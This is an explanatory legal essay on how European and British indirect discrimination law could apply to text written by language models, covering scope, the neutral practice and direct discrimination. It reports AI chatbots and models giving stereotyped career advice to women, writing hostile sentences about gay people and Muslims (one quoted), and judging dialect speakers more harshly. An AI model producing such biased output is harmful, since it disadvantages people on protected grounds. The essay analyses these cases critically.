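# Indirect discrimination law and text written by generative AI

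## Indirect discrimination and free-text generation: the background

In European equality law, indirect discrimination can occur when an organisation's rule applies to everyone in the same way but disadvantages some people more than others because of their sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, age, disability or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these characteristics protected grounds. The rule is unlawful if the organisation has no good enough reason for it. Legislators wrote the law with decisions about people in mind, such as who gets a job, a flat, a pay rise or a place at a school.

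Generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, now writes a lot of text about people. A recruiter might have a chatbot summarise a hundred applications, a school leaver might ask it which careers would suit her, and a parent might ask it for a bedtime story with a nurse in it. Whether indirect discrimination law applies to any of this text depends on how the legal test works and how the text is generated.

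### The legal test

Under Article 2(2)(b) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". An organisation has a defence if the practice serves a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary".

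A cleaning company might hire only people who write faultless Dutch. This condition is a neutral practice because it mentions no ethnic group and applies to every applicant. Would-be cleaners of foreign origin are compared with all other would-be cleaners, who are the comparator. The particular disadvantage is that far more people of foreign origin fail the condition and lose the chance of a job. As an objective justification, the company may argue that cleaners have to understand the warnings on chemicals. Safety is a legitimate aim, but a worker can read a warning label without being able to write faultless Dutch, so a court would probably find the condition unnecessary.

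Because the phrase "would put" is conditional, a court can reason from what a rule is liable to do, before anybody has counted the people it has harmed.

A claim also depends on two elements outside the definition, scope and proof. The case must fall within the directive's scope, a list of fields such as employment and housing. Under Article 8, the claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination (a prima facie case), and the respondent must then prove that there was none. Recital 15 of the preamble expressly allows national rules under which claimants rely on statistics.

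Direct discrimination is simpler than indirect discrimination. For example, a letting agent tells a caller with a Turkish surname that a flat has gone, then shows it to the next caller. The agent has treated one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination law, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Essop* (2017), deals with rules that were not aimed at a group but still put its members at a disadvantage, and is one way of trying to "level the playing field". The two kinds of discrimination also differ in the defences available. A respondent can justify an indirectly discriminatory practice by any legitimate aim, provided the means are proportionate. For direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, the Race Equality Directive allows only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

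Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, a study of how the EU's AI rules relate to non-discrimination law, stresses this point for direct discrimination in EU law. For indirect discrimination, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the Convention* cites *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech schools used tests of intellectual capacity to decide which children belonged in "special" schools for pupils with learning disabilities. The test designers had the mainstream Czech population in mind, and nobody analysed the results in light of Roma children's particular situation. Roma children were more likely to do badly and ended up in special schools in disproportionate numbers. The Court found indirect discrimination without having to establish that any official intended this result. A software company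 can likewise discriminate indirectly without meaning any harm.

### The instruments and who applies them

The Race Equality Directive and three other directives contain the test. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work, *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers sex equality in goods and services, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex equality in employment. All four define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words, and the June 2026 consolidated text of the 2006 directive keeps the original definition. All four also count harassment (unwanted conduct that degrades a person on a protected ground) as discrimination.

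A directive binds the member states, which must turn it into national law. National courts and equality bodies (public agencies that assist victims and publish reports on discrimination) apply that law to employers, landlords, shops and public offices. The Court of Justice of the EU rules on what the directive means. The directives set minimum standards, and a member state may protect people more generously, so a text that is lawful in one country could in principle be unlawful in another.

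Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above the directives and prohibits discrimination on a longer list of grounds. The official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces under *Article 21*, limit it to the EU's own institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice and national courts apply it within those limits, and Meding notes continuing debate about how far the Charter also governs relations between private parties.

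Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights belongs to a different system, the Council of Europe's, whose court sits in Strasbourg. National courts apply the article first, and the Strasbourg court hears complaints against states. According to the court's guide, Article 14 applies only when the facts fall within the ambit of another Convention right, such as respect for private life, though the state need not have violated that right. An applicant cannot sue an AI company in Strasbourg, but can at most argue that the state failed to protect people from what the company did.

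Great Britain has left the EU but keeps a similar test in Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes there, explains that the rule must put people who share a characteristic at a disadvantage. The British test also requires that the rule put someone personally at a disadvantage.

### How a language model produces text

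A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step engineers call sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the answer is complete.

The model first computes a score s for each candidate word, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

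P(word i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse said that" and the model scores "she" at 3, "he" at 1 and "they" at 0, ignoring all other words. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 98, 2 and 0.2 per cent. As T approaches zero, the probability of "she" approaches 100 per cent. The scores, and everything the model has learned about nurses, are the same in each case, so lowering the temperature is enough to turn a strong tendency to write "she" into a near certainty.

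The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns the patterns in that text, including writers' tendency to make nurses female. In the second, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that polite, useful and inoffensive text becomes more probable. This changes probabilities but does not write a rule into the model that a court could read. Even where the answers favour men for management posts, no line of code sets that preference.

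The model's output also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that the organisation running a chatbot usually places before the user's words. Most users never see it. A system prompt as short as "You are a careers adviser for a regional job centre; keep answers short and realistic" is enough to change the probability of every later word.

So a prompt has an output distribution, the whole range of texts that the model may return, each with its own probability, and any single answer is one draw from it. This makes a tendency hard to see from the outside. A careers chatbot might recommend applying for a management post in 60 per cent of its answers when the user signs as Thomas, but in 45 per cent when an otherwise identical message comes from Anna. A tester who sends each of these messages, known as paired prompts, once has a 33 per cent chance of seeing only Thomas get the recommendation,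 an 18 per cent chance of seeing only Anna get it, and a 49 per cent chance of seeing the two answers agree. One pair of answers therefore cannot reveal the fifteen-point gap, which is large by the standards of hiring decisions, and may even suggest a gap in the opposite direction. Testers can detect it only by collecting many answers to each message and counting the recommendations.

Several parties influence that distribution. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, distinguishes the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it in its own activity, for example as an employer or a public office. Meding writes that providers carry most of the Act's duties. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed that an organisation which starts using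 AI rarely makes all the relevant decisions itself, and that the effects of early design choices may become apparent only once the system is in use. With text generators, the division is fairly clear in principle. The provider chooses the training data and the behaviour training, while the deployer writes the system prompt, picks the task and can often set the temperature. But equality law places duties on employers, landlords and sellers of services, and those roles do not correspond exactly to provider and deployer.

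### Three uses of generated text

Meding points out that the use of a large language model is mostly not fixed in advance, since the same model can be used for cookie recipes and coding exercises. The legal position therefore depends less on the model than on what someone does with its text, and three uses need separate treatment.

Some generated text is used to make decisions about people. For example, a recruiter reads a generated summary of each applicant and invites five to interview, or a caseworker reads a generated note on a benefit claim. A person still makes the decision, but the text may determine the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes people's tendency to follow a computer's recommendation because they trust its apparent rationality, lack time, or want to limit their own responsibility. The study was about scores and rankings, and a summary could well be harder to resist.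 A recruiter can question a low score, but has no sign that anything is missing when a summary omits an applicant's two years of running a team.

Other text advises a user who asks, for example, which jobs to apply for, what salary to request, or whether to see a doctor. Nobody refuses the user anything. If the advice is more timid for women than for men, any loss to a woman comes through her own choice, perhaps months later, and she may ignore the advice.

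The third use is portrayal. For example, a model asked for a story about a nurse and a surgeon may make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man nearly every time. No woman loses a job, a service or money because of the story. Scholars call this representational harm, meaning harm from the way a group is depicted, and much of the public worry about biased AI text concerns it.

The statutory test assumes a practice that somebody applies, two groups that a court can compare, and a loss. Free text may lack any of these. The hiring summary comes closest to having all three, because applicants are a definite set of people and a missed interview is a familiar kind of loss. Even there, the practice could arguably be the employer's decision to use summaries, the system prompt, or a leaning that exists only as a set of probabilities. With advice, the groups are hard to identify, because every user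 words the question differently and Thomas and Anna can be compared side by side only in an experiment. With the nurse story, it is hard to say who is worse off.

The law has no formula for filling these gaps. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examined EU legislation and case law to see whether software could test for discrimination, and found that courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious a harm must be and what evidence counts. In their view, the legislation avoids fixed thresholds on purpose so that judges can consider the kind of harm and the group's history. They also point out that claims have usually begun when someone sensed that a rule or a refusal was unfair, and that people subject to automated systems often get no such signal. They were writing about automated decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice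 may notice even less. Anna receives a courteous, sensible answer suggesting that she gain more experience first, and she never sees the answer Thomas received.

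## Material scope: which generated texts the directives reach

A court must establish that a directive applies to careers chatbots before it can ask whether such a chatbot put Anna at a disadvantage. The fields a directive covers are called its material scope, and a claimant whose case falls outside them cannot rely on the directive, however one-sided the text was.

### Grounds and fields

The table shows which of the four equality directives applies to each ground in each field. A dash means that none of them does.

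| Protected ground | Employment | Vocational guidance and training | Education | Social protection | Goods and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 |
| Sex | 2006/54 | 2006/54 | – | 2006/54, occupational schemes only | 2004/113, except media and advertising content |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | 2000/78 | 2000/78 | – | – | – |

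Protection against racial discrimination has the widest scope. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a five-yearly review of the two directives from 2000, lists healthcare under social protection and housing under goods and services. A separate 1979 directive covers sex discrimination in state social security. All six grounds are protected only in employment and in vocational guidance and training.

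Suppose a bank's chatbot gives some customers vaguer answers about mortgages than others. Directive 2000/43 applies if customers with Turkish surnames get the vaguer answers, and Directive 2004/113 applies if women do. No directive applies if the customers who get them have mentioned a wheelchair, a mosque, a same-sex partner or a seventieth birthday, although they could rely on Directive 2000/78 if they were applying to the bank for a job.

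A second gap concerns groups that match no protected ground. Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Discrimination*, a book chapter on generative AI and EU law, that AI may disfavour groups that no legislator thought of. For example, a model might give curt answers to people who write without capital letters. These people would have a claim only if their group overlapped with a protected one, such as when many of them are dyslexic and the case concerns a job.

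### The 2008 proposal and wider national laws

On 2 July 2008 the Commission proposed a directive that would extend protection against discrimination on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond employment. The member states had still not agreed on it by November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). Adoption requires unanimity in the Council, so a single government can block it.

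In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, but by July it had reversed that decision (Euronews, 2025). It explained in a letter to ministers that the proposal had been one of 37 on its withdrawal list, and that it kept the text because the European Parliament and a large majority of member states supported it. It confirmed the decision in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025 and made the proposal a priority for 2026. Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed 'anti-discrimination' directive* (2025) reports that Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic were still blocking it on 1 December 2025. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, hoped for what Agence Europe called a potentially historic agreement. In its July 2026 review, the Commission still describes protection on these four grounds as a matter of employment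 and vocational training.

Germany opposes the proposal, but its law has gone further than the directives require since 2006. Section 19 of its General Equal Treatment Act prohibits discrimination in private insurance and in everyday mass contracts, which a business makes with anyone on similar terms. The section covers religion, disability, age and sexual identity as well as ethnic origin and sex. A German customer who gets worse answers from a bank's chatbot because of a disability may therefore have a claim that EU law alone would not give her.

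### Whether a public chatbot is a service

For women and ethnic minorities, goods and services is the field that could cover most generated text. Hacker and colleagues write that an AI chatbot typically counts as a publicly available service. That is right for most commercial chatbots, but a chatbot must meet two conditions to count, and some fail one of them.

One condition is economic, since EU law treats an activity as a service when somebody provides it for remuneration. The European Commission's 2026 review describes a recent ruling on one member state's public family housing, in which the Court of Justice held that letting the homes was a service because the tenants paid rent, even though the landlords were non-profit organisations. A chatbot with a monthly subscription clearly meets this condition.

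A chatbot that is free to its users may still be a service. In *Bond van Adverteerders* (1988), a case about cable television, the Court held that the person who receives a service need not be the one who pays for it. In *Mc Fadden* (2016), it reasoned that when a shopkeeper offered free Wi-Fi to attract customers, the cost of the Wi-Fi was part of the price of the shop's goods. A free chatbot that carries advertising, or that exists to win subscribers, is in much the same position. A town hall's chatbot is harder to classify, since taxes pay for it and the town sells nothing. The Court held in *Humbel* (1988) that state schooling was not a service, because the state was performing a duty towards its population and was not seeking gain. Directive 2004/113 applies to public bodies only where they supply services in this sense, so a woman who gets poorer answers from the town hall may fall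 outside it. Someone who gets poorer answers because of ethnic origin has better prospects, at least where the chatbot deals with benefits, healthcare or schools, because Directive 2000/43 covers those fields separately.

The service must also be available to the public. Hacker and colleagues describe a law firm that adapts a language model to draft individually negotiated contracts. Because only a select group uses the model and the contracts don't concern employment, its output may fall outside the directives altogether. The same applies to family letters that a person writes at home with a downloaded model, since Directive 2004/113 excludes private and family life.

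Where both conditions hold, the text is usually what the company supplies. A customer who receives a less thorough explanation of a mortgage has received poorer service, just as if a clerk had cut the conversation short.

### The exclusion of media, advertising and education

Article 3(3) of Directive 2004/113 excludes education and "the content of media and advertising". A woman cannot use the directive against a television series in which every surgeon is a man, or a washing-powder advertisement in which every cleaner is a woman. The directive also does not cover a school's tutoring chatbot that gives girls easier physics problems. If a chatbot's answer counts as media content, most complaints about how generated text portrays women would fall outside the directive.

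The directive does not define media. The European Parliament and Council's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010), a related law, offers some help. It defines an audiovisual media service as a service within the meaning of the EU Treaty, so something can be both media and a service, and calling a chatbot a service does not settle whether it is media. The definition also requires programmes for the general public under somebody's editorial responsibility, meaning that a person or company chooses what goes out. Nobody at a chatbot company chooses the answer Anna gets, which the software composes for her alone from her own question. The analogy is limited because the 2010 directive covers television and video and serves other purposes.

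If the exclusion exists to protect editorial choice, it makes most sense to look at what the user asked for. A customer who asks which savings account suits her gets advice, so the bank or chatbot company is supplying a service. An article that a model wrote is media content when a newspaper publishes it, and a generated slogan is likewise advertising. The parent's bedtime story about a nurse lies between these cases. The company supplies the story as a service to one customer, but the complaint concerns how a work of fiction depicts women, and the exclusion keeps complaints of that kind out of court. The Court tends to read exceptions to equal treatment narrowly, which favours the customer. A company could reply that Article 3(3) defines the directive's scope and is therefore not an exception.

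Directive 2000/43 has no such exclusion, so claimants who complain about ethnic stereotypes do not face this obstacle. That does not mean the directive covers published text. The European Commission's examples of harassment rulings include a 2025 decision by Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court that stigmatising online articles about Roma amounted to harassment. The Commission says this case falls outside the scope of both directives from 2000, as do Bulgarian and Italian rulings on social network posts and messages. The courts in those cases applied national law that reaches further than the directives. So an offensive article on a website is apparently not a supply of services to the people it offends. A chatbot that insults a Roma customer is in a different position because it is serving that customer.

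### Career advice: the Austrian Berufsinfomat

Career advice avoids both difficulties. In early January 2024 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, launched the Berufsinfomat, a chatbot for people looking for work or training. Previdelli (2024) reported in *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* that it combined ChatGPT with the AMS's own information. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said at the launch that the chatbot would offer people of all ages quick and fully automated guidance.

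Users soon complained. The OECD's *Austrian Employment Chatbot Reproduces Gender Bias* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records that the chatbot recommended science programmes to men and humanities programmes to women. According to the entry, the AMS developed the tool with the AI firm Goodguys, and the complaints led to efforts to correct the answers. Bianca Prietl, writing for Switzerland's Federal Commission for Women's Issues (EKF) in 2024, also cites the Berufsinfomat as a chatbot that repeated gender stereotypes.

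The AMS kept the tool, and its report for 2024 advertises it as smart AI advice on jobs and training, available in more than 100 languages. The careers portal that hosts it had 247,600 visitors that year. Thomas Mader, who runs the service's career information, described the tool in an AMS interview as a powerful answer to the challenges that AI poses for careers information. On the portal, the AMS warns users that they are not talking to a human and that machines make mistakes.

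The complaints are weak evidence of a pattern. The OECD's machine-written summary does not give the number of prompts or answers, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot steered nearly every woman towards the humanities or only a few. A handful of paired prompts can mislead in either direction, as the example of Thomas and Anna showed. The rate does not affect scope, however, which depends only on what kind of activity the chatbot carried out.

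The AMS chatbot's advice falls unusually clearly within the directives' scope. Directives 2000/43, 2000/78 and 2006/54 all apply to "access to all types and to all levels of vocational guidance", in the public and the private sector. Kopf described the chatbot's work as guidance, and the AMS presents it to the public as advice on jobs and training. The directives cover vocational guidance separately from services, so a claimant would not have to show that anyone paid for it. The exclusions in Directive 2004/113 would not block her claim either, because it would rest on Directive 2006/54. Advice about degree courses is also covered, because the Court held in *Blaizot* (1988), a dispute over student fees, that university studies generally count as vocational training unless a course serves only to improve general knowledge.

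The directives cover access to all types and levels of guidance. If equal access to the chatbot were enough to comply, as the AMS could still argue, the rule would lose most of its effect. A human adviser who saw every visitor but discussed engineering only with the men would be giving women access to a lesser kind of guidance. The advice also affects which jobs people later apply for, and so their access to employment.

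A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case. Millions of people ask one for career advice, but the company also offers it for recipes and computer code and has never presented itself as a careers service. A court could classify the advice as vocational guidance based on the conversation, or as part of a general service based on what the company offers. The classification matters little for a woman claiming sex discrimination, because Directive 2004/113 probably protects her as a customer. But it decides the case for a 58-year-old whom the chatbot advises to wait for retirement, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in vocational guidance but not in services. Little doubt remains if a company uses the system prompt to set up the same model as a careers adviser.

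### Statements about hiring

Some generated sentences state that employers should not hire a certain group, without advising the user or deciding anything. The Court of Justice has considered such remarks by people in three cases where no rejected applicant had come forward.

*Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008) concerned a Belgian firm that installed garage doors. One of its directors said publicly that the firm needed fitters but would not recruit immigrants, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Belgian equality body sued. The Court held that the statement was itself direct discrimination in recruitment, since it was likely to discourage people from applying.

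In *Accept* (C-81/12, 2013), a man whom the public saw as the boss of the Romanian football club FC Steaua București ruled out hiring a player who was said to be gay. He no longer had legal power to hire for the club, but the Court held that this alone did not clear the club, and that a national court could consider whether the club had clearly distanced itself from his words.

In *NH* (C-507/18, 2020), an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would not want to employ gay people in his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. The Court held that Directive 2000/78 covers such a statement if its link with the employer's recruitment policy is real rather than hypothetical. The speaker must be an employer or have a decisive influence on the employer's hiring, or at least appear to the public or the group concerned to have it. The statement must concern access to jobs with that employer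 and show an intention to discriminate. National courts must also consider the context, in particular whether the speaker made the remark in public.

Hacker and colleagues apply these rulings to a model that writes "do not hire" followed by the name of a protected group. The example is plausible. They cite a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, continued the words "a gay person is" negatively in 70 per cent of cases. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave positive or neutral continuations in 80 per cent. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the contrast indicates that much depends on how the developer trains the model.

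In their view, the sentence would still rarely be direct discrimination, because it has no connection with anybody's recruitment. A shop's chatbot that produces it while talking about something else is not describing the shop's hiring policy, and readers have little reason to think it influences whom the shop hires. *Accept* further strengthens the company's position. The football club had failed to distance itself from its supposed boss, whereas a company that warns users about its chatbot's mistakes, as the AMS does on its portal, has at least begun to distance itself from what the chatbot writes. A general warning might not be enough if the company learned of the sentence and left the chatbot unchanged.

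The result changes when the chatbot is used in recruitment. If an assistant on a supermarket's careers page tells a 58-year-old that the company prefers younger staff, the remark concerns jobs with that employer, and applicants will reasonably assume it reflects the supermarket's policy. Hacker and colleagues make the same exception for systems that companies build for recruitment or train on their own past hiring data.

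The remaining question is whether the remark was public, since the 58-year-old read it alone on a screen, while the lawyer in *NH* spoke on the radio. Hacker and colleagues argue that a person who receives such a sentence may infer that the same model is writing it to others, which they call "technology-mediated publicity by iteration". This inference is reasonable if the sentence is even slightly common. If a chatbot produces it in one of every thousand similar conversations, and 5,000 other people have such a conversation, on average five of them will read it too, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 per cent. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance falls to about one in 2,000, and the remark is close to private. A single screenshot is not enough to tell how often the model produces the sentence.

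Radio listeners know that everybody else has heard the same words, while a chatbot's reader can only suspect it. But the Court's concern in *Feryn* was that people would not apply, and a sentence can deter a reader from applying whether or not others saw it. Publicity is therefore probably the easiest of the three conditions for a claimant to argue around, and Hacker and colleagues also treat it that way.

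### Harassment by a chatbot

Hacker and colleagues think harassment is a better route. It requires unwanted conduct that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. They argue that the chatbot is itself a service available to the public, so a customer whom it degrades by saying "do not hire" suffers harassment in the field of services, even if the sentence has no link to any actual hiring. They would have courts presume that the chatbot repeats the sentence to other users, unless the company proves that it was an outlier.

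The argument works only for some grounds, and two of the chapter's own examples fall outside them. One is the sentence about not hiring gay people. The other is "Muslims are the enemies of humanity", a translation of a sentence that a German civil rights group obtained from Luminous, a model by the German company Aleph Alpha. As the table shows, the directives protect neither sexual orientation nor religion in services. A gay or Muslim customer who is harassed only in the service therefore has no claim under EU law, unless a court regards the remark about Muslims as ethnic. The argument does cover insults based on ethnic origin and, subject to the media exclusion, sex. For the other grounds, a claim depends on national legislation such as Germany's, or on the chatbot being part of a workplace, a recruitment process or a careers service.

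## The neutral practice: what is tested, and whose it is

A claimant whose case falls within a directive must next name the provision, criterion or practice that put her group at a disadvantage. Against the cleaning company, she would name the condition about faultless Dutch. When a model writes the text, she could name a single answer, the system prompt, the model, or the organisation's decision to use it. Her choice affects what she must prove and whom she can sue.

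### Four candidates in one hiring case

Suppose a logistics company receives 600 applications for jobs as a warehouse team leader. A language model writes a three-sentence summary of each one, and a recruiter uses the summaries to decide whom to interview. In the system prompt, the company tells the model to stress confident, polished communication. Two hundred applicants are of foreign origin and write German as a second language. The recruiter invites 24 of them (12 per cent) and 80 of the other 400 (20 per cent). Emre, one of the 200, ran a night shift for two years. His summary leaves this out, and the recruiter rejects him.

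Emre could identify his own summary as the practice, since it lost him the interview. British courts have considered whether a single decision can be a practice. In *British Airways v Starmer* (2005), an appeal tribunal accepted that an airline's refusal to let one pilot halve her hours was enough. In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a one-off act counts only if it indicates how the employer would treat similar cases. One summary is poor evidence of that, because the model might have put the night shift first on another run. Emre would have to run his application many times, and that would test the system rather than his summary.

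The system prompt is closest to the kind of rule the legislators had in mind. The company wrote it and applies it to everyone, and a court can read it. Suppose the company deletes the phrase about polished communication and repeats the exercise, and the recruiter now invites 34 of the 200 (17 per cent) and again 80 of the 400. The phrase then accounts for five points of the eight-point gap. If the prompt is the practice tested, the company would have to justify the phrase for warehouse work, but it would not have to justify the other three points. A company whose prompt reads "Summarise this application" would have nothing to justify, however much its summaries favoured one group.

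Naming the model as the neutral practice would point to the provider, whose training choices may explain the remaining gap. But the model also does many other jobs, and its average behaviour across them is little evidence of how it handles warehouse applications. To show that applicants are disadvantaged, Emre would have to test the model on applications with the company's prompt, and that would be a test of the company's use of the model.

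That use is the best candidate for the neutral practice. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, an article on European employment law, sees no difficulty in treating the use of an algorithm as a provision, criterion or practice. Defining the practice this way covers the whole eight-point gap, whatever mix of training data, prompt and temperature produced it. *Essop* supports this approach. Civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion, and ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference in pass rates.

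A broadly defined practice is also easier for the company to defend. It can justify the tool as a whole by the need to handle 600 applications quickly, but it would struggle to justify the word "polished". A well-advised claimant would therefore challenge both the use of the system and, if she can obtain it, the prompt. She would also need to specify the date of the practice she is challenging. If the provider updates the model in March, the company's practice changes without any decision by the company, and a test in June may measure a different system from the one that summarised Emre's application in January.

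### Output that is openly about a protected group

Indirect discrimination requires an apparently neutral practice. Suppose Emre's summary had stated that immigrants rarely make good team leaders. Hacker and colleagues conclude that an openly stereotyped sentence cannot be indirect discrimination, because it is not neutral. If the recruiter relied on the sentence to reject him, the rejection would be direct discrimination. If it appeared in a chat that led to no decision, it would usually be neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

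They suggest a way around this by looking at the system instead of each sentence. A nightclub's use of bouncers is a neutral practice, even if some bouncers occasionally turn guests away because of their skin colour. In the same way, a text generator could be a neutral practice that produces discriminatory sentences only in some circumstances, and a court could examine its overall effect on a protected group. Hacker and colleagues add that the claimant would still need to show a disadvantage that the law recognises, so the argument would do little to help a user who has merely read something unpleasant.

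The analogy is most useful to people who cannot prove what happened to them. A guest who heard the bouncer's remark has a direct discrimination claim against the club, and has no reason to swap it for one that the club can defend with a justification. A guest who was told only that the club was full can rely on figures showing that black guests get in less often. Most rejected applicants are in the second guest's position because they never see their summaries.

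The comparison is also weaker because a club can dismiss the individual bouncer who discriminates. A model's insulting and courteous sentences come from the same output distribution, so the company has no individual to blame. If one summary in fifty contains a remark about origin, the company is using a system that makes such remarks at a steady rate, and the higher that rate, the less convincing it is to call the system neutral.

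### The argument that many cases are direct discrimination

Whether a claim is classed as direct or indirect discrimination often decides the case. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups of drivers. The company can generally defend itself by arguing that no other method keeps passengers safe only if the claim is for indirect discrimination.

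In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth reject the common view that algorithmic bias is mainly indirect discrimination. Kelly-Lyth explains that a decision can be directly discriminatory in two ways, one of which is by using a criterion that is inseparable from a protected ground. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that an employer who refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant had discriminated on grounds of sex, even though all the candidates were women. In Kelly-Lyth's view, software that deducts points for the name of a girls' school also discriminates directly on grounds of sex.

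The other way is subjective, when the protected characteristic influences the decision-maker, consciously or not. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth extend this to software. If a model learned its preferences from the past choices of biased recruiters, they would treat its output as an automated form of the recruiters' bias. This argument is harder to apply to a general language model, which learned from millions of writers who were not making such decisions.

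Weerts and colleagues leave subjective bias aside and adapt a test for inseparable criteria from computer science. A criterion must be able to stand in for the protected ground, and the system must actually use it to someone's detriment. For example, Emre's application might mention that he chaired a Turkish students' association. This can clearly stand in for Turkish origin, because few people without Turkish roots chair one. To test whether the system uses it, an expert changes the entry to "students' association" and checks whether the summaries improve. Both steps matter for language models, which can infer a great deal about a writer from a letter without necessarily acting on it.

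Some links to a protected ground are too loose for this test. Weerts and colleagues discuss a hiring algorithm that judges applicants by their vocabulary. If education widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the algorithm will disadvantage religious applicants, but only because they tend to have less education. On the account they describe, this is ordinary indirect discrimination.

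The Court has not settled how closely a criterion must overlap with a protected ground, and Kelly-Lyth notes that it is unclear whether 80 or 90 per cent would be enough. The overlap can also be complete in one direction only. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but *Dekker* turned on the Court's view that the refusal could affect only women. In *CHEZ* (2015), the overlap was incomplete in both directions. A Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and the complainant was a shopkeeper who was not Roma. The Court held that a practice is apparently neutral only if it relies on factors that differ from the protected characteristic and are not equivalent to it. It also held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it because most residents were Roma.

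Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose a narrower definition of direct discrimination, which requires the discriminator to regard the protected characteristic as a reason for treating someone badly. The logistics company has formed no view about Emre's origin and may not know that his origin affects the model's output. On this account, his claim would be indirect unless a court attributed the model's bias to the company. The broader definition of direct discrimination fits the existing cases better, because EU law does not require intent.

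If a careers chatbot gives Thomas and Anna different advice in a paired-prompt test where only the name changes, the name is the reason for the difference. Since a first name usually reveals a person's sex, the test is evidence of direct discrimination. It would be indirect discrimination if the chatbot ignored names but gave timid advice to anyone who wrote tentatively, and more women than men wrote that way. One difficulty with the direct claim is that nobody can tell which women were affected. With the fifteen-point gap between Thomas and Anna, about 15 of every 100 women who send Anna's message lose a recommendation because of their sex.

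### Dialect as the hard case

A person's writing can reveal their dialect without mentioning their origin. Linguists have long studied how listeners judge speakers by dialect using the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to test 12 versions of five language models. They used tweets in African American English, including 2,019 with translations into standard American English, and never mentioned race to the models.

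The models associated the writers of the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where one such text was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.1 per cent for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.8 per cent. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that the models were not just marking down anything non-standard. Larger models were no less prejudiced. Training on human ratings had made the models describe African Americans more favourably when the prompt named the group, but had not changed their associations with the dialect. The most recent model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date.

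In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia articles, 50 in each of seven dialects, with standard German versions. They showed ten models one dialect text and one standard German text and asked which writer should, for example, visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. Their score is the number of stereotypical choices minus the number of opposite choices, divided by the total, so 75 stereotypical choices out of 100 give 0.5. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated role more than 95 times in 100. Of 120 combinations of model, trait and way of presenting the dialect, only three showed no significant bias.

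The models' bias was usually even stronger when the prompt named the dialect instead of including text written in it. Hofmann and colleagues had seen the opposite when they named African Americans. Developers train models to avoid racist statements, but Bui and colleagues observe that such safety work has largely overlooked dialect. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also found that labelling tweets as African American English made the bias worse, so naming a dialect apparently does not make models as cautious as naming an ethnic group does.

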